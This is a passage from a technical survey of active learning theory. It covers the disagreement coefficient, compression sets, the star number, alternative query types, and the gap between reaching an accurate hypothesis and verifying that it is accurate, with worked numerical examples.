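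For the threshold example with θ = 2, d = 1, δ = 0.05 and M = 10,000, the formula gives about 140 labels, while the exact average for CAL is 18. Much of the excess comes from the first step, which allows for errors of order (ln m)/m, whereas a threshold that fits m cases typically has an error of order 1/m.

A more careful argument removes that logarithm. Hypotheses in the version space can be wrong only inside the region of disagreement. Once the region is small, few of the new cases fall in it, and only those provide any information about the remaining errors. Their expected number is at most about θ·r_m·m, or roughly θd, so the logarithm that enters the error bound is that of θ rather than that of m. Wiener and colleagues state the resulting radius with its constants:

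(24/m) · [d ln(880 θ(d/m)) + ln(12/δ)].

They trace this inequality to work by Giné and Koltchinskii in 2006. To turn it into a count of queries, they apply it at m = 2, 4, 8 and so on, and treat the cases between two such checkpoints as a block. Each block has twice as many cases as the one before, but the chance of a query is about half as large, so the limit on the number of queries is roughly the same for every block. The number of blocks is of order log(1/ε). The radius has to hold at every checkpoint, so each one may use only a share of the failure probability δ, and this adds a very small term of order log log(1/ε). The refined bound, which they take from Hanneke's 2011 analysis, is

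c · θ(ε) · [d ln(e θ(ε)) + ln(log2(1/ε)/δ)] · log2(1/ε),

for ε and δ up to 1/2, where c is a constant that does not depend on the problem. For fixed δ, this has the order θ(ε)·log(1/ε)·(d log θ(ε) + log log(1/ε)).

The bound depends weakly on δ, because δ appears only inside a logarithm. Dividing δ by 100 adds ln 100, or about 4.6, to the bracket. With θ = 10, d = 10 and ε = 0.001, reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.0005 raises the bound by 12%.

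### Bounded and unbounded coefficients in numbers

This example shows how much θ matters when d = 10 and δ = 0.05. Planes through the centre of a sphere in ten dimensions have VC dimension 10. By Hanneke's limits, their θ is at most 9.9, which the calculation rounds up to 10. Rectangles in five dimensions also have VC dimension 10, but if every case is negative, their θ(ε) is 1/ε, for the same reason as the empty interval's. The table sets c = 1 and uses the simple figure d/ε for passive learning.

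| Target error ε | Passive learning, d/ε | CAL's bound, θ = 10 | CAL's bound, θ = 1/ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 40,000 |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 3,800 | 840,000 |
| 0.000001 | 10 million | 7,800 | 3.1 billion |

With θ = 10, reducing the error from one in a thousand to one in a million roughly doubles CAL's bound but multiplies passive learning's figure by 1,000. With θ = 1/ε, the bound is far above the passive figure, so it is useless. CAL can't do worse than a passive learner on the same cases, but it does no better for the all-negative rectangle.

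The constant c makes the guarantee weaker than it appears in the table. Wiener and colleagues prove a closely related bound on queries with a constant of about 1,800. If c were that large, the values in the θ = 10 column would fall below d/ε only for errors smaller than about one in 1.5 million. This is mainly a weakness of the proof, as with the compression set bound for the threshold.

### When the savings are exponential

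The simplest condition for exponential savings, given in the lecture notes *Active Learning* (Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz, 2010), is that θ is constant. This condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary, because the refined bound still contains only logarithms of 1/ε if θ(ε) grows like log(1/ε).

Wiener and colleagues establish the exact condition for CAL. They assume that the VC dimension is finite and that a passive learner, which returns any hypothesis that fits its labels, needs a number of labels at least proportional to 1/ε. Call a quantity polylogarithmic if it grows no faster than a fixed power of a logarithm. For a fixed class and distribution, the following statements are then equivalent:

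- the number of labels CAL needs is polylogarithmic in 1/ε;
- θ(ε) is polylogarithmic in 1/ε;
- with probability at least 8/9, P(DIS(V_m)) is at most 1/m times a polylogarithmic factor in m;
- with probability at least 19/20, the number of queries CAL makes among m cases is polylogarithmic in m;
- with probability at least 19/20, the size of the version space compression set is polylogarithmic in m.

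If θ(ε) grows like any positive power of 1/ε, however small, CAL's savings are not exponential, but they can still be large. For example, if θ(ε) = 1/√ε and ε is one in a million, θ(ε) is 1,000, while 1/ε is a million. CAL saves labels for small enough ε whenever θ(ε) grows more slowly than 1/ε.

The assumption about passive learning excludes problems that need few labels even when the examples are chosen at random. On such problems, CAL might need few labels even though θ is large. Without the assumption, a polylogarithmic θ still guarantees a polylogarithmic label count, but the converse can fail.

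The equivalence applies only to CAL. Another algorithm may achieve exponential savings where CAL does not, and margin-based learners, which query only cases close to their current boundary, can improve on CAL for some linear separators. The constants hidden in "polylogarithmic" may also depend on the correct hypothesis. For example, θ is bounded for every interval of positive width, and CAL's savings are exponential, but no single bound covers all widths. A guarantee for every correct hypothesis and distribution must use the largest θ across all of them, which the star number determines.

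θ remains useful when no hypothesis is perfect. With h* replaced by the best hypothesis in the class, it appears in the bounds for agnostic learning, next to factors that depend on the noise.

### What the compression set adds

The refined bound contains the product θ·d, which is much too large for some classes. Wiener and colleagues use the example of unions of k intervals, with cases drawn uniformly and the 2k endpoints evenly spaced. The VC dimension d is 2k, and θ is about 4k once ε is small, so θ·d is about 800 for k = 10. But a learner needs only the nearest case on each side of each endpoint, at most 40 in all, to know everything the labels imply. These cases form the version space compression set.

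The proof loses the factor of 20 when it replaces the version space with a ball. After m cases, a hypothesis that fits the labels can be wrong by about 1/m at each of the 20 endpoints, so its total error can reach about 20/m. The ball of that radius also contains hypotheses that are correct at 19 endpoints and wrong by 20/m at the remaining one. These hypotheses mislabel cases near that endpoint, so they are already ruled out by the labels, but they make the ball's region of disagreement about 20 times as large as that of the version space.

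With the compression set, the proof can do without the ball. Suppose n of the m cases determine the version space, and so also its region of disagreement. None of the other m − n cases lies in that region, because their labels are known. If the region had probability p, the chance of this would be at most (1 − p)^(m−n), which is at most e^(−p(m−n)). There are at most (em/n)^n ways to choose the n cases. Multiplying the two, setting the result equal to δ and solving for p gives

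p ≤ [n ln(em/n) + ln(1/δ)]/(m − n).

The reasoning is the same as in the passive bound for a finite class, except that the choice is of n cases instead of a hypothesis. For the ten intervals, with n = 40, m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound limits the region of disagreement to 2.6% of the cases, while its true average size is about 0.4%.

Wiener and colleagues add up these probabilities to obtain a label bound in which the size of the compression set replaces θ·d. They also prove a matching lower bound for CAL, up to logarithmic factors, which was not possible with θ. They show that θ is at most the larger of 512 and 16 times a high-probability bound on the compression set size, and that the compression set size is at most about d times θ, up to logarithmic factors. An estimate of the compression set size therefore gives an estimate of θ, and they use this to obtain new results for two families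 of problems.

One family consists of linear separators in k dimensions, where the cases come from a mixture of a fixed number of normal distributions. Each distribution must have a diagonal covariance matrix of full rank, so its features vary independently and none is constant. The size of the compression set is then at most of order (log m)^(k−1), whichever separator is correct. This holds even when every label is −, which is so damaging for intervals and rectangles. A separator then fits the data if its positive side contains no cases, and that depends only on the cases at the outer edge of the cloud, which are few in a large normal sample.

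For fixed k, the label count for CAL is of order

(log(1/ε))^k · log(log(1/ε)/δ).

The best earlier bound, by El-Yaniv and Wiener, had an exponent of order k² and grew with a power of 1/δ instead of with log(1/δ). The new bound is a substantial improvement, but its exponent still makes it impractical in high dimensions. For ε = 0.001, (ln(1/ε))^k is 48 when k = 2 and about 250 million when k = 10. A better proof cannot remove this growth altogether, because Wiener and colleagues cite a lower bound showing that, for some of these distributions, CAL's number of queries grows at least as fast as (log m)^((k−1)/2).

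The other family consists of rectangles in k dimensions with independent, continuous features, where every rectangle in the class has a probability of at least λ. In this case the compression set stops growing. With probability at least 1 − δ, it contains at most

(8k/λ) ln(8k/δ)

cases, however large the sample is. At most 2k positive cases determine the smallest rectangle B around all the positive ones. Beyond each of the 2k sides of B, the nearest negative case directly facing that side limits how far a rectangle can stretch in that direction. Once the sample is large enough for B to have a probability of at least λ/2, a random case beyond a side faces it directly with at least that probability. So a search outwards from each side soon finds one, after passing about (2/λ) ln(4k/δ) cases at most. For k = 2, λ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 923 cases, whether the sample contains ten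 thousand or ten million.

CAL's label bound for rectangles is therefore proportional to k log²k, down from k³ log²k in earlier work, and to 1/λ, with further logarithms of 1/ε and 1/δ. For this class, CAL is also close to the best that any algorithm can do. Wiener and colleagues prove that with uniform cases, at least two dimensions, λ of at most 1/4 and small enough ε, every active learning algorithm needs at least about

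max{k log2(1/(4kε)), (1 − δ)/max(ε, λ)} − 1

labels for some correct rectangle. If λ is a fixed number such as 0.1, this matches CAL's bound up to logarithmic factors. The term with λ reflects the cost of finding the first positive case, which no query rule can avoid when the rectangle could be in any of about 1/λ places.

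## Noise-free problems that allow no savings

If the positive region can be arbitrarily small, finding a first positive example can take so many labels that active learning saves none. Dasgupta proved this in 2005 for every learner that can only request labels, however it chooses them.

### One label for each hiding place

Suppose the learner must find an interval on [0, 1], with cases drawn uniformly and a target error of 0.001. The line is divided into 999 equal slots, each slightly wider than 0.001, and the correct interval fills one slot, chosen at random. A query in any other slot returns − and rules out only that slot, so the learner can only try another.

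After n queries, the learner has found the interval with probability at most n/999. Otherwise it must guess. Two different slots have a total width of more than 0.002, so no hypothesis can be within 0.001 of both, and a guess can be good enough for only one of the remaining slots. The probability of success, averaged over the slots, is therefore at most (n + 1)/999, and for some slots it is no higher than this average. To succeed 95% of the time, a learner needs at least 949 labels, whereas a binary search for a threshold needs ten.

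A passive learner would need about 3,000 random labels to hit the right slot with the same probability, because many of its cases fall in slots it has already checked. Choosing the queries saves about two thirds of the labels, but both label counts grow with 1/ε, so the savings never become exponential. Allowing the correct interval to be empty does not make the problem easier. If it is empty, the learner receives only − answers, and it can't safely return the empty interval while many slots are unchecked, because any of them might contain the positive cases.

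Dasgupta's own example used straight lines to classify cases spread around a circle. A line can cut any short arc off the circle, so the arcs serve as the slots. In general, the argument needs one hypothesis and about 1/ε others, each differing from it on a separate set of cases whose probability is about ε.

### The star number

Hanneke and Yang turned this pattern into a number that depends only on the hypothesis class. Take a central hypothesis h_0 and some cases x_1, …, x_s. The cases form a star set if the class contains witnesses h_1, …, h_s such that h_i disagrees with h_0 about x_i and agrees with it about all the other cases in the set:

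DIS({h_0, h_i}) ∩ {x_1, …, x_s} = {x_i} for every i.

The witnesses can label cases outside the star set in any way. The star number s is the size of the largest star set, or infinity if there is no largest one. Every shattered set is also a star set, so s is at least the VC dimension d, and it can be far larger, as it is for intervals.

Thresholds have s = 2. If the central threshold is 0.5, the cases 0.4 and 0.6 form a star set, because a threshold at 0.35 changes only the label of 0.4 and one at 0.65 changes only the label of 0.6. A third case can't be added, because it would be on the same side of 0.5 as one of these two, and any threshold that changes the label of the farther case also changes the label of the nearer one.

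For intervals, s is infinite. A star set can have any number of cases, because the central hypothesis can be an interval that contains none of them, and each witness can be a tiny interval around just one. Rectangles also have infinite s. So do linear separators in two or more dimensions, since a line can separate any one of the chosen points on a circle from the rest.

A minimum width makes the star number s finite. Suppose each interval has width at least w and may extend beyond the range [0, 1] from which the cases come. Place the cases slightly more than w/2 apart, and let the centre be an interval outside [0, 1], which labels them all negative. An interval of width w with its midpoint at one case then contains no other case, which gives a star set of ⌊2/w⌋ cases, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. A star set with this centre can't be much larger, because the witness for a case must fit between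 that case's two neighbours, which therefore have to be more than w apart. Hanneke and Yang also check the other possible centres and conclude that s is at most ⌊2/w⌋ + 2. For w = 0.2, s is between 10 and 12.

*The Star Number and Eluder Dimension* (Hanneke, 2024) also interprets s as the VC dimension of the collection of version spaces, where each version space is treated as a set of hypotheses. The label that h_0 gives to x_i eliminates the witness h_i and no other witness. A learner could therefore leave any subset of the s witnesses in the version space by requesting the right labels. A large star number means that the class contains many hypotheses that a learner may have to eliminate one by one.

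Hanneke also proves that an infinite class with a finite star number must have an infinite Littlestone dimension. This dimension is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on a learner that predicts labels one at a time. Thresholds are one such class, because the adversary can keep placing the next case in the middle of the remaining gap. Approximate differential privacy limits how much one person's data can affect the learned rule, and earlier work showed that a class can be learned under this limit only if its Littlestone dimension is finite. So for an infinite class, no method can guarantee both this kind of privacy and large label savings on every distribution.

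### How many labels the best learner needs

Let Λ(ε, δ) be the minimax label complexity in the realizable setting. Hanneke and Yang prove that, for ε below 1/9 and δ below 1/3, it is at least a constant times

max{min(s, 1/ε), d, ln(min(1/ε, |H|))}

and at most another constant times

min{s, d/ε, sd/ln s} · ln(1/ε),

with any logarithm below 1 replaced by 1. The term min(s, 1/ε) in the lower bound comes from the search through slots, with the cases of a star set in place of the slots.

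If s is finite, the number of labels grows only with log(1/ε) once ε is small enough. If s is infinite, every learner needs at least on the order of 1/ε labels in the worst case, and the upper bound matches that of passive learning up to logarithmic factors. The table gives the two bounds for three classes, using s = 10 for the intervals of width at least 0.2. Both constants are set to 1, so only the growth of the bounds is meaningful.

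| Hypothesis class | s | d | Bounds at ε = 0.001 | Bounds at ε = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 2 | 1 | 7 to 14 | 14 to 28 |
| Intervals of width at least 0.2 | 10 | 2 | 10 to 60 | 14 to 120 |
| All intervals | Infinite | 2 | 1,000 to 14,000 | 1 million to 28 million |

A finite star number may still be too large to help. Intervals of width at least 0.001 have a star number of about 2,000, so for any target error ε above 1/2,000 the lower bound is 1/ε, the same as for the class of all intervals. According to Hanneke and Yang, most classes of interest in learning theory seem to be among the hard ones.

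Neither bound contains δ. Without noise, the only randomness is in which cases are drawn, and a learner can guard against an unlucky draw by collecting more unlabelled cases, which do not count towards label complexity.

No formula that uses only s and d can be tight for every class, so part of the gap between the two bounds is unavoidable. Hanneke and Yang describe a class in which up to d of s separate cases may be positive. These positives can be so rare that the learner has to find most of them to reach error ε, and the number of labels it needs is close to the upper bound. In another class with the same s and d, each rule either gives any labels to d fixed cases or makes a single other case positive, and the number of labels needed is close to the lower bound. The first, harder class can be embedded in linear separators and in rectangles if the dimension is high enough, so the upper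 bound is nearly tight for them.

### The worst case of earlier measures

Before the star number s was introduced, researchers had measured the difficulty of active learning with several quantities that depend on the distribution or the sample, including the disagreement coefficient θ and the size of the version space compression set. Hanneke and Yang found that almost all of these quantities equal s for the worst-case distribution or sample.

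The proof for θ is short if the number of cases is finite. If each case in a star set of size s has probability 1/s, the ball of radius 1/s around h_0 contains every witness. Its region of disagreement therefore covers all the cases and has probability 1. Dividing this probability by the radius gives a ratio of s.

θ can't exceed s. In any ball of radius r around h*, each hypothesis differs from h* on a set of cases with probability at most r, and the union of these sets is the ball's region of disagreement. Suppose we discard hypotheses one at a time for as long as the sets of the others still cover the region. Each remaining hypothesis then has at least one case that no other remaining set covers, since otherwise we could discard it too. These cases form a star set centred at h*, so at most s hypotheses remain. The region therefore has probability at most s·r, and the ratio of that probability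 to r is at most s.

Similarly, the whole compression set is a star centred at h*. No label in it is redundant, so for each case in the set, some hypothesis contradicts that case's label and fits all the others. Other measures with the same worst case include Dasgupta's splitting index, which describes how well a random case can separate hypotheses that are far apart. If nothing is known about the distribution, switching between these measures can't produce a guarantee of exponential savings for a class with infinite s.

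CAL uses close to the fewest queries possible for a given s. Hanneke notes that it finds the labels of n random cases with s·log n queries, up to logarithmic factors. For thresholds, this agrees with the average of about 2 ln n calculated earlier.

The distributions that make these problems hard concentrate the cases on a star set, and many real distributions do not. Planes through the centre of a sphere have an infinite star number in three or more dimensions, because such a plane can cut any short arc off a circle of latitude. A distribution confined to that circle reproduces Dasgupta's example. If the cases are spread evenly over the sphere, however, the circle has probability zero, and every plane through the centre divides the sphere in half, so the positive region is never small. Dasgupta, Kalai and Monteleoni (2009) cite a 1997 result by Freund and colleagues that about k·log(1/ε)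 labels are enough for this distribution in k dimensions, compared with about k/ε for passive learning.

For a given distribution, the disagreement coefficient θ limits how many hypotheses can each differ from h* on a separate region of the same probability. If there are n such hypotheses, θ is at least n, as in the earlier example with 100 hypotheses. For data spread uniformly on a sphere in 100 dimensions, θ is at most 31.4, so there are at most 31 such hypotheses for any correct plane, even though the star number is infinite.

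### Letting the person search

Besides knowing the distribution, a learner can get around the lower bound by asking other kinds of question. The argument about slots assumes that each answer reveals the label of a single case, and other questions can reveal more. For intervals, any positive example lies between the two ends, so once the learner has one, it can find each end by binary search. With ε = 0.001, this takes about 20 labels instead of 949.

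People can often supply such an example themselves. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues, 2016) describes a developer building a hate speech filter. A random batch of text may contain no hate speech, but a simple web search finds plenty. The paper formalises this as a search query, in which the learner presents a set of hypotheses and the person returns a correctly labelled case that all of them get wrong, or reports that there is none.

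The case must contradict the whole set because a counterexample to one hypothesis may tell the learner very little. For instance, if the learner's current interval is slightly too wide, a person could point to a mistake right at its edge, which would reveal nothing about any other case.

Their algorithm, LARCH, combines searches with CAL. It uses a sequence of increasingly rich classes, such as unions of at most 0, 1, 2, … intervals.

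1. LARCH starts with the simplest class, which contains only the rule that labels everything −.
2. It asks the person for a case that every remaining hypothesis in the current class gets wrong.
3. If the person finds one, LARCH moves to the simplest class that can fit all the labels so far.
4. If the person finds none, LARCH stops if it has already reached the target error, and otherwise halves the error it allows.
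5. It runs CAL on the current class and returns to step 2.

The first successful search returns a positive case, which leaves only the single intervals that contain it. The disagreement coefficient of these intervals is at most 4, whereas that of all intervals grows with 1/ε. If the correct rule is a union of k intervals, LARCH needs at most k + log2(1/ε) searches, or about 13 for three intervals and ε = 0.001. It also needs on the order of k³ log(1/ε) + k² log³(1/ε) labels, up to further logarithmic factors, so the total number of answers no longer grows in proportion to 1/ε.

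Beygelzimer and colleagues also prove that a well-chosen search reduces the region of disagreement at least as much as any label. For example, suppose the learner is looking for a threshold and would otherwise query the label at 0.5. It can instead ask for a case that every threshold up to 0.5 gets wrong. If the correct threshold is 0.7, the person can return any case from 0.5 up to 0.7, labeled −. If the correct threshold is 0.5 or less, no such case exists, so the person answers "none" and the learner can infer that 0.5 is positive.

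Answering "none" is much harder than labeling a case, because it is a claim about all the cases that could occur rather than just one. If someone searches for hate speech, overlooks a rare kind of it and keeps answering "none", LARCH will stop with a rule that misses it. The person's label for the case they return must also match the best hypothesis. Beygelzimer and colleagues consider this reasonable because the person can pick an example they have no doubt about, whereas someone answering a label query has to judge whatever case comes up. They expect a search to take more effort than a label, so LARCH makes few searches.

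In an earlier form of the idea, the class-conditional query of Balcan and Hanneke, the learner gives the person a finite set of cases and asks for one with a specified label. Searching that set is less work than searching everything, but the set may contain no useful example, or the person may miss the one it contains.

### Questions about regions and comparisons

A region query requires less of the person than a search does, because the answer is only yes or no. The learner names a region and a label, and the person says whether all the cases in the region have that label. *Active Learning with Simple Questions* (Kontonis, Ma and Tzamos, 2024) shows that such questions remove the obstacle for intervals. If all the cases in a pool of 10,000 are negative, the learner can confirm this with one question. If the positives form an interval, the labels from left to right form at most three runs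 of identical labels. A binary search with questions such as "Are all the cases from here to there negative?" finds the end of a run in about 14 steps, so about 40 questions label the whole pool. For k intervals and n cases, the number of questions is of order k·log n.

A similar result holds for every class with finite VC dimension d. On n cases, such a class can produce only about n^d different labellings. The learner goes through the cases in order, predicts for each the label that most of the remaining labellings give it, and sets aside the labellings that disagree. Each step keeps at least half of the remaining labellings, so the share left can't fall from above two thirds to below one third in one step. Once the share is between these values, the learner stops and checks whether all its predictions so far are correct, using one region query for the predicted positives and another for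 the predicted negatives. If they are all correct, it discards the labellings it set aside; otherwise, it discards the ones it kept. Either way, it eliminates at least a third of the labellings, so the number of questions is of order d·log n.

But for some classes, the regions have to be about as complicated as the hypotheses themselves. Kontonis and colleagues prove that with simpler regions, the number of questions grows as a power of n. A complicated region may be hard to explain to the person answering. In two dimensions, however, the regions are simple. Two lines can divide the pool into four nearly equal quarters. The boundary between + and − is a straight line, so it misses at least one quarter, and eight questions are enough to identify such a quarter and its label. Repeating this on the remaining cases labels a pool of 10,000 with roughly 260 questions.

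The person has to know that a statement holds for every case in a region. Kontonis and colleagues point out that checking for an exception can be much easier than labelling all the cases. This is plausible if the whole region has the same label for a simple reason, but less so if the person has to inspect each case. One overlooked exception can lead the learner to mislabel many cases at once. Kontonis and colleagues prove their guarantees under the assumption that every answer is correct, and leave mistaken answers as an open problem.

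A comparison query asks which of two cases is closer to the boundary between + and −, which avoids statements about whole regions. The answers help because distance from a straight boundary changes at a constant rate along any line. Suppose points a and b are both positive and a is closer to the boundary. The distance then keeps increasing along the line from a through b, so every point beyond b is also positive. Kontonis and colleagues report that Kane, Lovett, Moran and Zhang showed in 2017 that n points in the plane can be labeled with about log n queries when both comparisons and labels are allowed. The same work found that this improvement disappears in three dimensions without assumptions about the points. The person answering the queries must be able to judge degree, for example which of two borderline posts is closer to being acceptable, and the answers must agree with the geometry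 that the learner uses.

### Cases that the learner constructs

Synthesised queries do not help with the interval problem, because a constructed point also lies in only one slot and the learner still has to check the slots one by one. Such queries are much more useful for lines. Suppose a line cuts a tiny arc off the circle that holds all the cases. Within the circle, the negative side is hard to find, but far outside it, each side of the line takes up nearly half of all directions. A learner that can request labels there soon finds a negative point and can search back towards the boundary. Kontonis and colleagues cite a general result that about k·log n labels are enough to label n cases with a linear separator in k dimensions, if the learner can query any point in the space.

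*Robust Regression of General ReLUs with Queries* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma, 2026) shows how much this freedom can matter when the labels are numbers. It studies rules of the form max(W·x − t, 0), a basic building block of neural networks. Such a rule returns zero on one side of a plane and increases linearly on the other. The cases have k features and follow a standard normal distribution, and a share p of them have a non-zero label. The error is the average squared difference between the learner's predictions and the labels.

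Even if all labels are correct, a learner that can query only cases from a pool of m needs on the order of k/(p log m) labels to bring its error below about p, up to further logarithmic factors. The only exception is when the pool is larger than any polynomial in k. Each non-zero label gives one equation for the k unknown weights, so the learner needs about k non-zero labels and has to search the pool for each one. A learner that can construct cases has to search only once, because after finding one non-zero label it can query points nearby, where many labels will also be non-zero. With k = 100 and p = 0.001, and ignoring constants and logarithms, a learner that constructs cases needs about 1,100 labels, while one limited to the pool needs about 100,000.

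The algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues also works when some labels are corrupted, although its error may then be a constant multiple of the best possible. It uses about k + min(1/p, 1/ε) queries, again ignoring logarithms. The 1/p term comes from the initial search, which a learner with correct labels could avoid by querying points very far from the centre, as in the example of the circle. But the normal distribution places almost no points that far out, so an adversary could set all their labels to zero by corrupting only a tiny share of the distribution. The learner must then search for non-zero labels closer in, where they are rare, and Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that nearly 1/p queries are unavoidable.

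With human labellers, the difficulty from Baum and Lang's experiment remains: a person may have no meaningful answer to give about a constructed case.

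## Savings that the learner cannot confirm

A learner can have a good hypothesis long before its labels show that the hypothesis is good. If the correct interval of positive points is empty, a learner that guesses "everything is negative" is right before it requests any labels, but it needs about 1/ε negative labels to rule out a positive interval of width ε. In *The True Sample Complexity of Active Learning*, Balcan, Hanneke and Vaughan (2010) distinguished the number of labels needed to reach a good hypothesis from the number needed to verify that it is good. They proved that active learning helps far more often if the labels needed for verification are not counted.

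### Two ways of counting labels

Both counts apply to noise-free labels and to an active learner that returns a hypothesis h_t after at most t requests. A function S(ε, δ, h*) is a label complexity if, for every correct hypothesis h* in the class and every t ≥ S(ε, δ, h*),

P[err(h_t) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ.

For a verifiable label complexity, the learner also returns a number e_t, its own upper limit on the error, which it has to calculate from what it has observed. The condition is then

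P[err(h_t) ≤ e_t ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ.

CAL can use the largest distance between two hypotheses in its version space as e_t, the upper limit on its error. Any learner that must detect when it has reached error ε needs such a limit, so its label count is verifiable. In passive learning, the label counts with and without verification usually differ by no more than a constant factor.

An active learner can need far fewer labels to find an accurate rule than to confirm that the rule is accurate. Intervals on [0, 1], with cases drawn uniformly, are an example. Balcan and colleagues describe a learner that queries random cases until it finds a positive one, then runs a binary search for each end of the interval. If it never finds a positive case, it returns the all-negative rule. For an interval of width w = 0.01, 299 random labels include a positive case with probability 95%. Locating the two ends takes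 22 more labels for ε = 0.001, or 42 for ε = 0.000001, so making the error a thousand times smaller raises the total only from 321 to 341. The learner can also confirm this result, because every interval that fits the labels contains the positive case and has one end in each of two small gaps.

If the interval is empty, the learner never reaches that stage. After n negative answers at evenly spaced points, an interval of width almost 1/(n + 1) could still lie between two neighboring points. With 341 labels, the learner can guarantee only that its error is at most 0.003, although its actual error is zero. It would need about a million labels to guarantee an error of at most one in a million.

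This is compatible with the lower bound of about 1/ε for intervals, where the correct interval can become narrower as ε shrinks. Balcan and colleagues instead fix the interval before letting ε shrink, so the 1/w labels for the initial search stay constant. They point out that the two counts no longer differ if the bound cannot depend on the correct hypothesis.

### Fewer labels for every fixed target

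Their main theorem covers every class with finite VC dimension and every distribution of cases. Let S_p be the label complexity of some passive learner. Then there is an active learner whose label complexity S_a satisfies

S_a(ε, δ, h*) / S_p(ε/4, δ, h*) → 0 as ε → 0

for every correct hypothesis h* for which S_p grows without limit. The remaining hypotheses are ones that the passive learner already identifies, up to differences of probability zero, from a finite number of labels. Since passive learning needs at most a constant times 1/ε labels for fixed d and δ, the active count is o(1/ε), which means that its ratio to 1/ε tends to zero.

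The theorem gives no rate at which the ratio falls. A label count of 1/(ε ln(1/ε)) would satisfy it, and that is only about 14 times smaller than 1/ε for an error of one in a million. The theorem also sets no threshold for how small ε must be before the savings begin, since this can depend on h*.

Balcan and colleagues obtain exponential savings by dividing the class into simpler subclasses. They run a learner such as CAL in each one with a share of the labels, then compare the resulting hypotheses in pairs. Each comparison uses only cases on which the two hypotheses differ, so exactly one of them is right on each case. A fixed number of labels is therefore enough to identify the better hypothesis when one is clearly better, however small their errors are. With two candidates and δ = 0.05, their procedure uses 366 labels for the comparison. The comparison ranks the candidates but does not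 measure the winner's error, so the learner may still be unable to confirm that it has succeeded.

For intervals, one subclass contains the all-negative rule and the other contains all intervals of positive width. The same approach gives exponential savings for unions of at most k intervals under any distribution, for decision trees on a uniform cube, and for linear separators on a uniform sphere that need not pass through its centre. If a separator puts a share λ of the cases on its smaller side, its disagreement coefficient in k dimensions is at most of order √k/λ. The learner does not know λ, and a small λ can delay the savings for a long time.

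The approach even applies to any class whose hypotheses can be listed as h_1, h_2, and so on. If each hypothesis forms its own subclass, the number of labels needed for h_i is

2i² · ⌈72 ln(4i/δ)⌉,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The formula does not contain ε, but for the tenth hypothesis and δ = 0.05 it gives 96,400 labels. The order of the list is in effect a bet on which hypotheses are likely to be correct, and a poor bet is expensive.

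Finite VC dimension does not guarantee exponential savings. Balcan and colleagues prove this with an infinite tree in which each hypothesis labels the nodes on one path from the root as + and all other nodes as −. A learner that knows the positive node on one level still has to search its children for the next. The number of children can grow so quickly that, for arbitrarily small values of ε, the search takes about 1/√ε labels. Other versions of this construction bring the count as close to 1/ε as desired, even though the VC dimension is 1. Balcan and colleagues call the distributions in these examples "somewhat contrived", but such distributions can also occur with lines and rectangles in the plane.

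### Turning a passive learner into an active one

The active learner in this theorem must be designed for a known distribution of cases. In *Activized Learning*, Hanneke (2012) removed this requirement with a procedure, called an activizer, that can use any passive learner. The activizer receives a passive learner and a budget of n labels, chooses the queries, and gives the passive learner a larger labelled sample than n random labels would provide.

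An activizer must make the ratio of active to passive labels tend to zero, apart from a constant factor in ε. It must do this for every correct hypothesis and distribution on which the passive learner's label count is finite and grows faster than any power of log(1/ε). Binary search is enough for thresholds because it gives the passive learner correct labels for a whole pool of cases.

A simple disagreement-based version spends half its budget of n labels on random cases and calculates the version space V. It then goes through n/(4Δ) further cases, where Δ is a deliberately high estimate of P(DIS(V)), queries or infers their labels as CAL does, and gives them all to the passive learner. If n = 1,000 and Δ = 0.01, the passive learner receives 25,000 labelled cases. But if the region of disagreement still covers everything, it receives at most 250, fewer than the 1,000 that random labelling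 would have provided.

Hanneke defines the disagreement core of h* as the limit of DIS(B(h*, r)) as r shrinks to zero. Under a uniform distribution, the core of a threshold is a single point, the core of an interval of positive width is its two endpoints, and the core of an empty interval is the whole line. Hanneke shows that the simple version is an activizer for every passive learner if and only if the core has probability zero for every correct hypothesis and distribution. If the core has probability p > 0, the probability of the region of disagreement never falls below p, and θ(ε) is at least p/ε.

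Savings that the learner cannot confirm often arise when the correct hypothesis is simpler than the class allows. If the class contains unions of two intervals and the correct rule is a single interval, a second tiny interval could be almost anywhere, so a disagreement-based learner keeps querying labels to look for it.

Hanneke's solution is to infer labels even when some hypotheses in V still disagree about them:

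1. Choose a random case x_1 from DIS(V), and divide V into the hypotheses that label it + and those that label it −.
2. If x_1 lies in the disagreement core, both halves contain hypotheses arbitrarily close to h*. A label on which all the hypotheses in one half agree is therefore correct, except on a set of cases with probability zero.
3. Request the label of a new case only if there is disagreement about it within both halves.

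Suppose x_1 = 0.3 and all the labels so far are negative, including those at 0.299 and 0.301. Any interval that labels x_1 positive must fit between those two points, so it labels 0.8 negative. The learner therefore infers a negative label at 0.8. But a tiny interval around 0.8 would also fit the data, so CAL would have to query that point.

The inference is wrong if the correct interval lies around 0.8 and the initial labels missed it. With enough initial labels, the learner would find any interval of positive width, but it cannot tell how many are enough. Hanneke's procedure repeats the test with many random choices of x_1 and takes a vote, to reduce the risk from a bad choice.

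More complicated classes may require using several cases at once to split V, with one part for each possible labelling of them. At most d cases are needed, because the class cannot shatter more. The right number depends on h*, so the procedure tries every number from 0 to d, trains the passive learner on each resulting sample, and compares the d + 1 hypotheses in pairs. Hanneke proves that this works for every passive learner and every class of finite VC dimension. A single active learner therefore needs only o(1/ε) labels for every correct hypothesis and every distribution.

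### Four kinds of learning curve

A learning curve shows the expected error after n labels. *Universal Rates for Active Learning* (Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) classifies the best curves that one learner can guarantee on every realizable distribution. A rate R(n) is universal if the expected error is at most C·R(cn), where the constants C and c may depend on the distribution and the correct labels. A uniform rate requires the same constants for every distribution and labeling.

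Every class falls into one of four groups. Three kinds of infinite tree determine which:

- In a Littlestone tree, each node is a case with one branch for each label.
- In a star tree, a node at depth n holds n + 1 labelled cases and has n + 1 branches, each of which reverses the label of one case.
- In a VCL tree (for Vapnik, Chervonenkis and Littlestone), a node at depth n holds n + 1 cases and has a branch for each of their 2^(n+1) possible labellings.

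In all three trees, for each finite path from the root, some hypothesis must fit the labels along that path. The table compares the active rates with the passive rates that Bousquet and colleagues established in 2021.

| Trees that the class allows | Best active rate | Best passive rate | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No infinite Littlestone tree | Arbitrarily fast | e^(−n) | Thresholds on the integers |
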